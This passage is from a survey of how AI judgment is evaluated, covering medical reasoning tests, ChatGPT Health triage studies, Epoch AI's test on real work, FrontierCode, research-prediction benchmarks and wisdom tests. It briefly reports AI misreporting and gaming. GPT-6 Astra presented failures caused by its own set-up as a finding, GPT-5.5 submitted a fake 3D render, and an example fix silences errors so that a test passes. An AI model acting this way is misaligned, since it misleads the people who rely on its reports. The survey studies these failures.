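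The models matched or beat students on several of the ten tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or senior doctors. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* compares their performance to that of first- or second-year students. The models usually did much better on multiple-choice medical exams.

Their typical mistake was to overreact, choosing −2 and +2 too often and seldom recognising that a finding should change nothing. The Gateway reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. Fournier and colleagues write that beginners have the same difficulty, because it takes experience to say confidently that a finding has no significance.

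Some of this may come from how models use the answer scale rather than from a failure of medical reasoning. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage showed in 2013 that someone who chose the cautious answer, 0, for every question on one script concordance test would have outscored most of the people who took it. A model that tends to give strong answers can therefore lose marks despite knowing the medicine. Researchers could check by telling a model how often the panel uses each point on the scale and seeing how much its score improves.

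Bridgewater's forecasting team found that language models hedge too much, which may be consistent with the overreaction. A doctor can overreact to each new finding and still be too unsure of the final diagnosis, particularly if the findings point in different directions.

The PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, somewhat supported this idea, since the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, which answers directly. In the published version, however, the reasoning model o3 scored highest. Reasoning models did use the extremes too often, but o3's score shows that this doesn't always outweigh the benefits of reasoning.

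Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models still have trouble with uncertainty. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, diagnosed 200 radiology cases and stated their confidence. They could answer "I don't know", and confident mistakes lost the most points. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model scored 758. The score combines confidence with the ability to read images, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from overconfidence.

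Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* (2026) reports a similar weakness in text. The 21 models tested were good at naming the final diagnosis when they had all the information about a case. Early in a case, when a doctor should keep several possible diagnoses open, the models failed to give an adequate list more than 80% of the time.

AI has done better when its answers are scored against a patient's later diagnosis. In a 2026 *Science* paper, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two physicians the first notes on real emergency patients. The model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 67.1% of the patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. O1-preview, an early version of the same model, had scored only 58.2 on McCoy's test. O1 may simply have been better than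 o1-preview, or a model may be able to find the right diagnosis while misjudging how much each finding should count.

### ChatGPT Health and the urgency of care

Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often need to know how soon to see a doctor. Sorting patients by urgency is called triage, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 partly to help with it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test run between 9 and 11 January, within days of the launch. Most of the researchers were at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. The product was then using a version of GPT-5 mini that reasons before answering.

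The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with test results as well. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had difficulty getting to a doctor, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This produced 960 messages, none written by patients. In each message, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask a question first.

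Three physicians set the answer key. For half the messages they accepted two neighbouring levels, and for the other half only one. The results for the second half were:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
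| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the patient needed for 33 of the 64 emergency messages. It advised more urgent care than needed for 83 of the 128 messages from people who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies, because the 64 messages describe only two patients. One has an asthma attack that an inhaler has not stopped, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers added strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, ChatGPT Health recommended an emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses would reduce the under-triage rate to 17%, so the rate depends on which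 emergencies the researchers choose.

The individual errors are more informative about judgment than their rate. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a rise in carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis case, when the message described only symptoms, every response identified the condition and sent the patient to an emergency department. When the message included blood test results, 5 of 16 responses advised waiting, sometimes because other results were normal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the product recognises textbook emergencies but does worse when the danger lies in how an illness will develop.

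Irrelevant information also changed ChatGPT Health's responses. When one patient described suicidal thoughts, it displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't measure suicide risk, it displayed the helpline in none of the 16. Comments from friends or relatives also changed the advice, but mostly within the range that the physicians accepted.

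### How much the answer format matters

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the measured error came from the form of the questions and answers. They gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They either kept the original wording or rewrote it as a patient might, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written reply. Two model graders assigned each written reply to one of the four levels of urgency.

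| Question | Reply | Correct on all cases | Under-triage of the emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Written | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Every written reply that counted as under-triage advised the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get medical help that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The graders scored only the main recommendation, so they classed this advice as below emergency level. Across all cases, the advice in 60% of written replies depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

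This is a serious objection to treating 51.6% as a fixed property of AI. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they collected new replies for each format, so the models' advice may have changed as well as their marks. They also did not test ChatGPT Health. With the original question, the newer models referred the asthma patient with test results to an emergency department every time, whereas ChatGPT Health did not in 13 of 16 responses. The format was the same, so it can't explain that difference. The newer models may be better, or ChatGPT Health's settings may have made it less likely to send people to hospital.

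For the asthma patient without test results, most of the models' answers counted as under-triage in every format, but the answer key may be wrong. A physician who reviewed the study for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think this patient had to go to an emergency department. The three physicians who set the key had agreed closely, but all three belonged to the research team and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. Their agreement shows that they read the guidelines the same way, which is weaker evidence that the key is right than agreement among doctors who had never seen each other's sources.

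Later results from another set of questions are better, though not directly comparable. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) reports on three chatbots that answered patients' questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

None of these studies let a patient reply. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, regards real-world triage as the decisive test and thinks human clinicians currently have the advantage there. In a randomised trial at Oxford, language models working alone from written scenarios identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who discussed the same scenarios with the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without AI. The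 participants left out important details and often misunderstood or ignored the advice. A model that handles a complete written case well may therefore still fail to ask for an important missing detail. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this by writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions and every model gets the same information.

### When the panel is wrong

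Panels can agree on a mistake, especially in fields where experts seldom learn how their decisions turned out. Suppose a hospital checks its records of 1,000 patients with sudden breathlessness and finds that 200 (20%) had a clot in the lungs. Of the 150 who had recently taken a long flight, 31 (21%) had one. Knowing about the flight should then barely change the estimated chance of a clot, so the right answer to the earlier question was 0. Yet under the panel's scoring, 0 earns 0.17 and +1 earns full marks.

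The scoring therefore can't show that a model has better judgment than the panel. A model that outscores the typical expert has agreed with the majority more often than experts do, and this may be easy for language models because they learn from what many experts have written. Agreeing with experienced doctors is a reasonable goal for a medical student, but a worse one for a system that might notice something the doctors have missed.

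Test makers could solve part of this problem by keeping the experts' answers but giving full credit to the answer that records of patients' later outcomes support, as in the flight example. They could then also see where the panel went wrong and whether models made the same mistake. But hospitals find clots only in the patients they scan. If doctors are quicker to scan patients who have flown, the records will make flying look more dangerous than it is.

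Patient records can't show what would have happened after a different treatment. If researchers have compared two treatments in a randomised trial, the result can serve as the answer key for the average patient. Employers have a rougher equivalent for situational judgment tests, called empirical keying, which gives credit for the responses that successful employees tend to choose. But supervisors usually decide who counts as successful, and they may prefer employees who think as they do.

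A correct answer can also come from poor reasoning. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) had 209 medical students write down the reasons for their answers and compared these with the experts' reasons to find out how often this happens. Testers could ask models for their reasons too, although the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its answer.

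Published answer keys add the risk of contamination. The answers to the British doctors' paper, with explanations, have been online since 2023. The chatbots' average of 66% suggests that they had not simply memorised the key, but they may have seen some of the answers. Gatzka and Volmer release their key only on request, and nine of the ten tests in McCoy's collection had never been published. The Mount Sinai team has put its cases online for other researchers, which will make the cases less useful for testing future models. Changing an important fact in each case, as in the altered versions of the swine flu file, would help expose a model that relies on memory.

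Test makers could also choose panel members for their accuracy. They could first give doctors old cases with known diagnoses, then have only the most accurate doctors set the answer key for cases where the truth is unknown. This would work best if the two sets of cases were similar, since a doctor who is good at recognising blood clots may not be as good at deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery.

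## Judgment in research and professional work

A situational judgment test or triage question ends once the test-taker chooses an answer, but professional work usually continues after a choice. A researcher who has picked a question still has to design the study, notice when something has gone wrong, and decide which results deserve attention. To test this kind of judgment, an evaluator has to give a model a whole piece of work to do and then judge whether the result is good.

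### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that the preference for checkable answers keeps benchmarks from doing this well. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, contains realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, but AI's effect on the economy remained small. Epoch, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, decided to test models on its own staff's work instead.

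Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in the latest results, from November, none of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a previous round in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

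Epoch graded the work by hand, using the criteria it would apply to an employee. A model's score is the share of these criteria that its work met, and Epoch could hand over the task only if the score were 100%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the models may have met the easier criteria, so this score does not mean that they could do two thirds of the job.

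In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Yet the two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Models that tie overall can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee separated the index into subjects. GPT-6 Astra had a record score of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

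One of the October tasks was to run a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra capped the length of their responses so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. An experienced researcher would have first suspected a problem with the set-up. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer drew a simple one. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

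Hong found related weaknesses in the newer models. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt makes other errors more likely to go unnoticed, since people often discover a faulty experiment or a buried result only when they review their work. The models did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. That might be good enough for an organisation that already pays contractors for such analysis and checks their work.

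The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to grade by hand, because a model grader with the same preference would have given the models higher marks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes a related problem, that model graders share the limitations of the models they grade. For example, GPT-5.5 once submitted a fake 3D render, which a grader could detect only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry. A model grader that can't reliably operate the software won't make that check.

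### One employer and a few tasks

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered made sense if the aim was to find what they still can't do, but it also made them more likely to fail at everything that remained. The failure on every task is therefore partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks.

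The gap between the two leading models is also uncertain. Suppose the difference between their scores varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for work as varied as charts and research plans. With 11 tasks, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points, as large as the gap. Having only one attempt per task adds to the uncertainty, because a model might do much better or worse on a second try.

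Working without feedback is also stricter than the conditions most new employees face. In the February study that preceded this one, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on a draft article over two rounds. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho concluded that it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. Feedback may help newer models more.

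*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the two leading models in the opposite order, using 206 tasks made with 14 specialised partners in fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it did badly at software engineering. Fable 5.2's lead at Epoch may therefore reflect the kind of work Epoch does, or its taste in charts and prose, more than better judgment in general.

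The finding that models fall short of a professional standard has more support. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated projects lasting several weeks. The models have to work through thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's test, met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. That figure is low partly because a model has to meet every criterion in a task. A model that met each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all 20 on only 12% of tasks. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria, which strict scoring can't explain.

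Professional work also includes problems that the client didn't think to ask about. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client, Anna, moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Owners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly answered that Anna would meet this condition on either date. It did not mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027 and could lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past then. The agent would have received full marks under an answer key that covered only her question.

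Surge AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it benefits if they believe their models still lack professional judgment. The example is still a good one, because the warning the agent left out follows from the same rule that it applied correctly.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Benchmarks can usually check a model's code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. But programmers on a shared project also have to satisfy its maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the main code.

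Suppose a program crashes when someone uploads an empty file, and a model has to fix it. The model makes the program ignore all upload errors. The program no longer crashes, so the change passes the test. A maintainer would still reject it, because the program would now also report no error when the disk is full and a user's file is lost. The maintainer might also object if the model had reorganised three unrelated files.

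The difference between code that passes tests and code that is ready to merge can be large. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real programming tasks. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests about 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would accept a model's code change. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would accept. Their criteria cover correctness, the quality of the tests the model writes, code style and whether the change stays within its purpose. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to avoid rejection by the maintainer. A change that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other change earns the weighted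 share of the criteria it meets.

For example, a change that passes every blocker and meets criteria worth 7 of 10 points scores 70%. If it also removed a security check, and the maintainer had listed that as a blocker, it would score 0. The average score is therefore not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. If a model averages 45%, at least 45% of its changes passed the blockers, because no change can score more than 100%.

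Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version with more kinds of work, such as security patches, and stricter requirements for design and thoroughness. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
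| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 |

Anthropic later reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the new version. The scores of the six models in the table were within 8 points of each other on version 1.1 but spanned 22 points on version 2.0. The wider spread may reflect differences in judgment that the old version didn't detect. It may also have arisen because the new tasks are larger and weaker models lose track of long jobs, or because developers had tuned some models to tasks like those in the older version.

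FrontierCode replaces a maintainer's decision with a rubric the maintainer wrote in advance. As with any rubric, a model could lose marks for a better design than the maintainer imagined. The rubric also can't show whether a change turned out well. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says models fail to anticipate the long-term consequences of a change, among other things, but these consequences take months or years to appear. Researchers could also test models against a project's history, by checking whether they can tell which merged changes the maintainers later had to undo.

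### Predicting which research idea will work

Researchers also need judgment before they begin, because they have time to test only a few of their ideas. Experienced scientists often have what they call research taste, a sense of which ideas will work. Evaluators can measure one part of it by describing two ideas, asking which will do better, and comparing the answer with the result of the experiment.

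*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. Test-takers see two versions of a neuroscience abstract, the original and one with an altered result, and have to identify the original. For instance, the original might say that a drug increased activity in some part of the brain, and the altered version that the drug reduced it. Language models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

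Luo and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the two texts and counted the more probable one as its answer, so the models did not have to explain their choices. This is a fair test of whether a model has absorbed the patterns of a field, but an altered abstract may read slightly less naturally than a real one, and language models are very sensitive to that. The abstracts came from finished studies, so the models never had to judge whether an experiment was worth doing.

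Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested a choice closer to the one a researcher faces. They collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, which reduces the risk that it had read the results.

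The trained system was right 77% of the time on the full test. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while 25 human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model without the special training, also did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool.

The experts' score doesn't rule out research taste, because researchers usually choose among ideas in a narrow area they know well and can run a quick trial before committing to one. Published papers are also an unusual sample, because failed ideas seldom become papers. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the system on unpublished ideas, and it was 63.6% accurate. That is better than guessing but much lower than 77%, so some of the system's skill may depend on what gets published.

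In newer tests, AI agents do the research. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one called FrontierCS 2. Researchers at Berkeley deleted the central contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers, and an agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that works better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

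This result is remarkable because the agents were competing with published research. But researchers had already decided that each problem was worth solving, and the agents could see from the gap in the code where the solution belonged. They could also measure their progress as they worked. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra had none of these advantages, and it mistook its own faulty set-up for a discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) used a benchmark called InnovationEval to look at AI research more broadly, and its early answer was that AI cannot yet automate it.

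### A growing chasm or a delay

These results fit the "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between checkable and open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4's mathematics problems but 65% on the test of Epoch's work. On that test, models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments and interpreting results, as one would expect from Wei's argument.

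But a difference in scores today can't show that the gap is growing. The mathematics score counts correct answers and Epoch's score counts criteria met, so 98% and 65% are not on the same scale. Scores also can't rise much further once a test is nearly solved, so any progress on open-ended tasks will appear to narrow the gap even if mathematical ability is still improving faster.

The alternative view is that open-ended skills are improving along the same curve, but with a delay. Some of the best evidence comes from computer use. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. According to Epoch AI, time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but were growing at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. A 64-fold gap,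 which is within that range, is six doublings, so screen-based work would be about three years behind at that rate.

Operating a computer is a poor measure of judgment. Copying an article to a website is tedious, but anyone can check whether it was done correctly. Ho expected slower progress on work whose quality is hard to define. He gave AI an even chance of reproducing a complex interactive website by late 2027 and of writing a publishable article by late 2028 or early 2029, even though he found writing the article easier himself. He reasoned that coding is more lucrative for AI companies and that they can't easily measure improvements in writing.

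Recent progress on open-ended work has still been fast. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, now reports a significant increase in the automation of digital work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still finds important areas where AI falls well behind people, but says the gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. At Epoch, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to about 82% between two rounds less than a month apart. OpenAI's did not rise, so it would be premature to extrapolate a trend from these results.

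The two views differ on whether the delay grows as tasks get longer. Suppose that models master day-long checkable tasks in 2026 and day-long open-ended tasks in 2028. If they master week-long checkable tasks in 2027 and week-long open-ended tasks in 2029, the delay is constant at two years. If the week-long open-ended tasks take until 2032 instead, the delay has grown to five years, and the chasm is real. Epoch could measure this by repeating the same tasks for several years, as long as it kept the ones that models had already mastered.

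Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that the delay depends on whether anyone can score the skill. Strong general reasoning did not help o3 predict which ideas would work, which counts against the hope that judgment improves automatically as models get better at mathematics. But a few thousand recorded results were enough to train a model to do it fairly well. Maintainers' standards took much more work to record, since the 150 tasks in the original FrontierCode required at least 6,000 hours from experts. Models may take longest to learn which questions deserve study, because nobody has a record of what researchers would have found by asking different ones.

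## Tests built on psychological theories of wisdom

Psychologists who study wisdom have scored how people reason about problems such as family quarrels. Advice on these problems can't be checked against a court ruling or a maintainer's standards, and events seldom show whether different advice would have worked better. AI researchers can use the same methods to test judgment in language models. But the methods assume that someone who talks thoughtfully about a problem has usually thought about it, which may not be true of these models.

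### The Berlin interviews

In Paul Baltes's Berlin interviews, people practise thinking aloud before they hear a dilemma, such as the one about the 15-year-old girl who wants to marry, and say what one should consider and do. Raters score a transcript of the answer on five criteria:

| Criterion | What an answer about the girl might include |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge about life | Teenagers' plans often change within a year or two |
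| Procedural knowledge (how to handle life's problems) | Ask what she hopes marriage will solve before arguing with her |
| Lifespan contextualism (how age, culture and circumstances matter) | A pregnancy, a fatal illness or a country where early marriage is common would change the problem |
| Value relativism (tolerance of different priorities, within limits) | Her family may care more about religion than schooling, but nobody should force her to marry |
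| Recognising and managing uncertainty | Nobody knows whether the relationship will last, so suggest a long engagement that she can end |

Each rater learns only one criterion, and two raters score each transcript on that criterion from 1 to 7. This prevents a rater who admires one part of an answer from giving higher marks to the rest. The overall score is the average across the criteria, and few people score above 5.

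Someone who says only that 15 is too young to marry gets a low score, even though most people would agree with that answer. The raters reward the considerations behind a recommendation, so the score doesn't measure whether the advice would help the girl.

### Wise reasoning and the failure of self-report

Igor Grossmann, now at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put less weight on knowledge about life and more on how people approach a conflict. According to Robson's 2024 BBC article *Dear AI*, Grossmann's raters look for five things: recognising the limits of one's knowledge, seeing that the situation may change, considering several perspectives, searching for compromise, and seeking a resolution. Some of the conflicts came from letters to the American advice column Dear Abby. People with higher scores reported happier relationships, less brooding and greater life satisfaction, and the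 scores predicted well-being better than IQ alone did.

Interviews and trained raters are expensive, so psychologists also tried asking people to rate their own wisdom. A questionnaire might ask how strongly someone agrees with "I try to see all sides of a problem". A person who knows how often they fail to do this may give themselves a lower rating than an overconfident person would. In 2018 research with 4,463 people, Justin Brienza and colleagues found that general questionnaires of this kind were subject to self-deception and the wish to make a good impression.

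Their alternative, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, has people recall a specific recent conflict in detail and then report how they thought about it at the time. These reports appeared free of the same biases. They also showed that how wisely a person reasons is only modestly consistent from one conflict to the next, so a single dilemma is a poor test of a person. Robson describes one regular pattern, known as Solomon's paradox, in which people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own.

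Some wisdom tests ask people to recall a recent conflict, which a chatbot usually doesn't have. General questionnaires seem to work no better for models than for people. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared models with human experts who assessed people's level of functioning. On a questionnaire about intellectual humility, the models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0. Higher scores did not go with more consistent decisions in either group. This result is more informative for the experts, whose scores varied four times as much as the models'. The models' scores varied so little that a connection would have been hard to detect.

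### Scoring two answers to one dilemma

Scoring what someone says about a dilemma avoids self-praise but creates another problem, as an invented case illustrates. Ruth and Clara have inherited their mother's house in equal shares. Ruth gave up her job to care for their mother for five years and still lives there. Clara has debts and wants to sell. A friend of theirs asks for advice and gets two answers.

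Answer A: "This is a complex situation, and nobody can know the whole story. Both sisters have valid perspectives, and feelings may change over time. With open communication, they can find a compromise that respects both their needs and resolves the conflict."

Answer B: "Ask when Clara has to repay her debts. If she has a few years, Ruth could stay while she looks for work, then pay rent on Clara's half until they sell. If the lender wants the money now, they should sell and give Ruth a larger share for the care she provided. Ruth probably feels she has earned the house, and Clara may feel that nobody asked her to help. They should settle that before they discuss money."

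A lenient rater gives a point for each of Grossmann's five elements that an answer mentions, while a strict rater counts only the elements that affect the advice.

| Element | A, lenient | A, strict | B, lenient | B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Possibility of change | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Several perspectives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
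| Resolution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The lenient rater prefers answer A. Answer B contains no explicit admission of ignorance, but it includes a question about the most important missing fact and gives different advice depending on the reply. Answer A would fit a dispute between neighbours about a fence just as well. This suggests that a simple way to check for stock phrases is to attach the answer to a different dilemma and see whether any of it stops making sense. The Berlin criteria also give some protection against stock phrases, because answer A contains no knowledge about debt, grief or caring for a parent.

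Real raters use finer scales and train with examples, so they would probably do better than the lenient rater here. But language models have more opportunity than people to learn which phrases please a reader. Answer A is reassuring throughout, and *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that training on people's preferences often rewards agreement and reassurance more than correction.

### Choosing among strategies

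*Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), an opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Grossmann, offers a theory of what a wise answer should contain beyond the right phrases. It treats wisdom as a set of abilities for problems that calculation can't solve. The values at stake may have no common scale, the possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or the situation may keep changing.

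People approach these problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce possible answers. Some are heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and others are formal procedures, such as a medical risk score. Another is narrative thinking, in which people use causes and analogies to imagine how a choice would play out.

These strategies often disagree. "Put family first" suggests letting Ruth stay in the house, while "pay your debts first" suggests selling it. Metacognitive strategies manage the disagreement by finding the information each strategy needs, choosing between them and checking whether the result is plausible. Johnson and colleagues name six that matter for wisdom:

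- intellectual humility, or awareness of what one doesn't know
- epistemic deference, or willingness to rely on someone else's expertise
- scenario flexibility, or considering different ways a situation could develop
- context adaptability, or noticing what makes a case similar to others or different from them
- perspective seeking
- viewpoint balancing

One of their examples is Daphne, a leading cardiologist who realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms (humility). She consults a junior colleague who knows more of the patient's history (perspective seeking), considers whether the patient is too unusual for the colleague's expertise to apply (context adaptability), and adopts the colleague's view (deference). With humility alone, Daphne would have admitted her ignorance but had no diagnosis, which is roughly where Answer A stops.

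Johnson and colleagues believe that AI is weakest in these skills. They cite findings that models invent answers instead of admitting ignorance and misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Most of that research dates from 2024 and 2025, and the article reports no experiments of its own. One cited study found that the prompt "could you be wrong?" leads models to bring up possible errors and biases, so some models may already have the relevant knowledge but not use it unless prompted.

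Training may not teach that habit, because it usually rewards a model's output regardless of how the model chose its approach. Johnson and colleagues suggest rewarding a model only when it picks both a suitable strategy and a good answer. In Ruth and Clara's case, a model that correctly recommended selling but never asked about the lender would get no reward.

Johnson and colleagues also propose a test. Researchers would start from the dilemmas psychologists use with people and write new, detailed versions, since the originals may be in models' training data and a wise choice depends on details. Human raters would score the reasoning as well as the outcome, and models could take over the scoring if their scores agreed with the human ones. Some dilemmas would concern the AI itself, such as whether an agent should carry out an ethically debatable request. They acknowledge that a model's explanation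 may not match what produced its answer, so the test could give a high score to a model that is only good at describing wise choices.

### How models have scored

For Robson's article, Grossmann ran a small trial similar to this proposal, in which GPT-4 and Claude Opus answered prompts based on the Dear Abby letters and three research assistants scored the answers. One letter was from a newly married woman whose husband insisted they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4's answer got two points out of three for recognising possible change, for seeking compromise and for predicting a resolution, but none for humility or for considering different perspectives.

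GPT-4's answer did mention both partners' needs, so the assistants evidently wanted more than a mention before they gave credit for perspectives. Both models typically showed this pattern. Grossmann's impression was that the models did better than people on several dimensions but not on humility. But he called the analysis "quick and dirty", no people answered the same prompts, and both models are long out of date.

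*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise when a person is torn. It contains 345 detailed, high-stakes dilemmas, such as a doctor deciding who gets a kidney when a close friend is one of the patients. For each dilemma, the model gets a description of an invented character's values and must answer yes, no or ambiguous when asked whether the character would find a particular action acceptable.

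When the character felt equally strongly about both sides, the right answer was "ambiguous". GPT-5 chose it 24% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 51%, where guessing would give 33%. The best of the 14 models, from Mistral, reached 63%. When the character saw both sides but put one first, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time. GPT-5 seems to have understood the descriptions but strongly tended to give a definite answer. Two people who answered questions on a sample of 50 dilemmas were right 93% of the time overall.

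Some models expressed doubt and then ignored it. In one example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the character might see the action as a necessary evil, then answered "no". A rater looking for humility in the text could have given credit for reasoning that had no effect on the decision. The test mostly measures whether a model understands someone else's values, because the description settles the right answer. It doesn't require the model to decide what the character should do.

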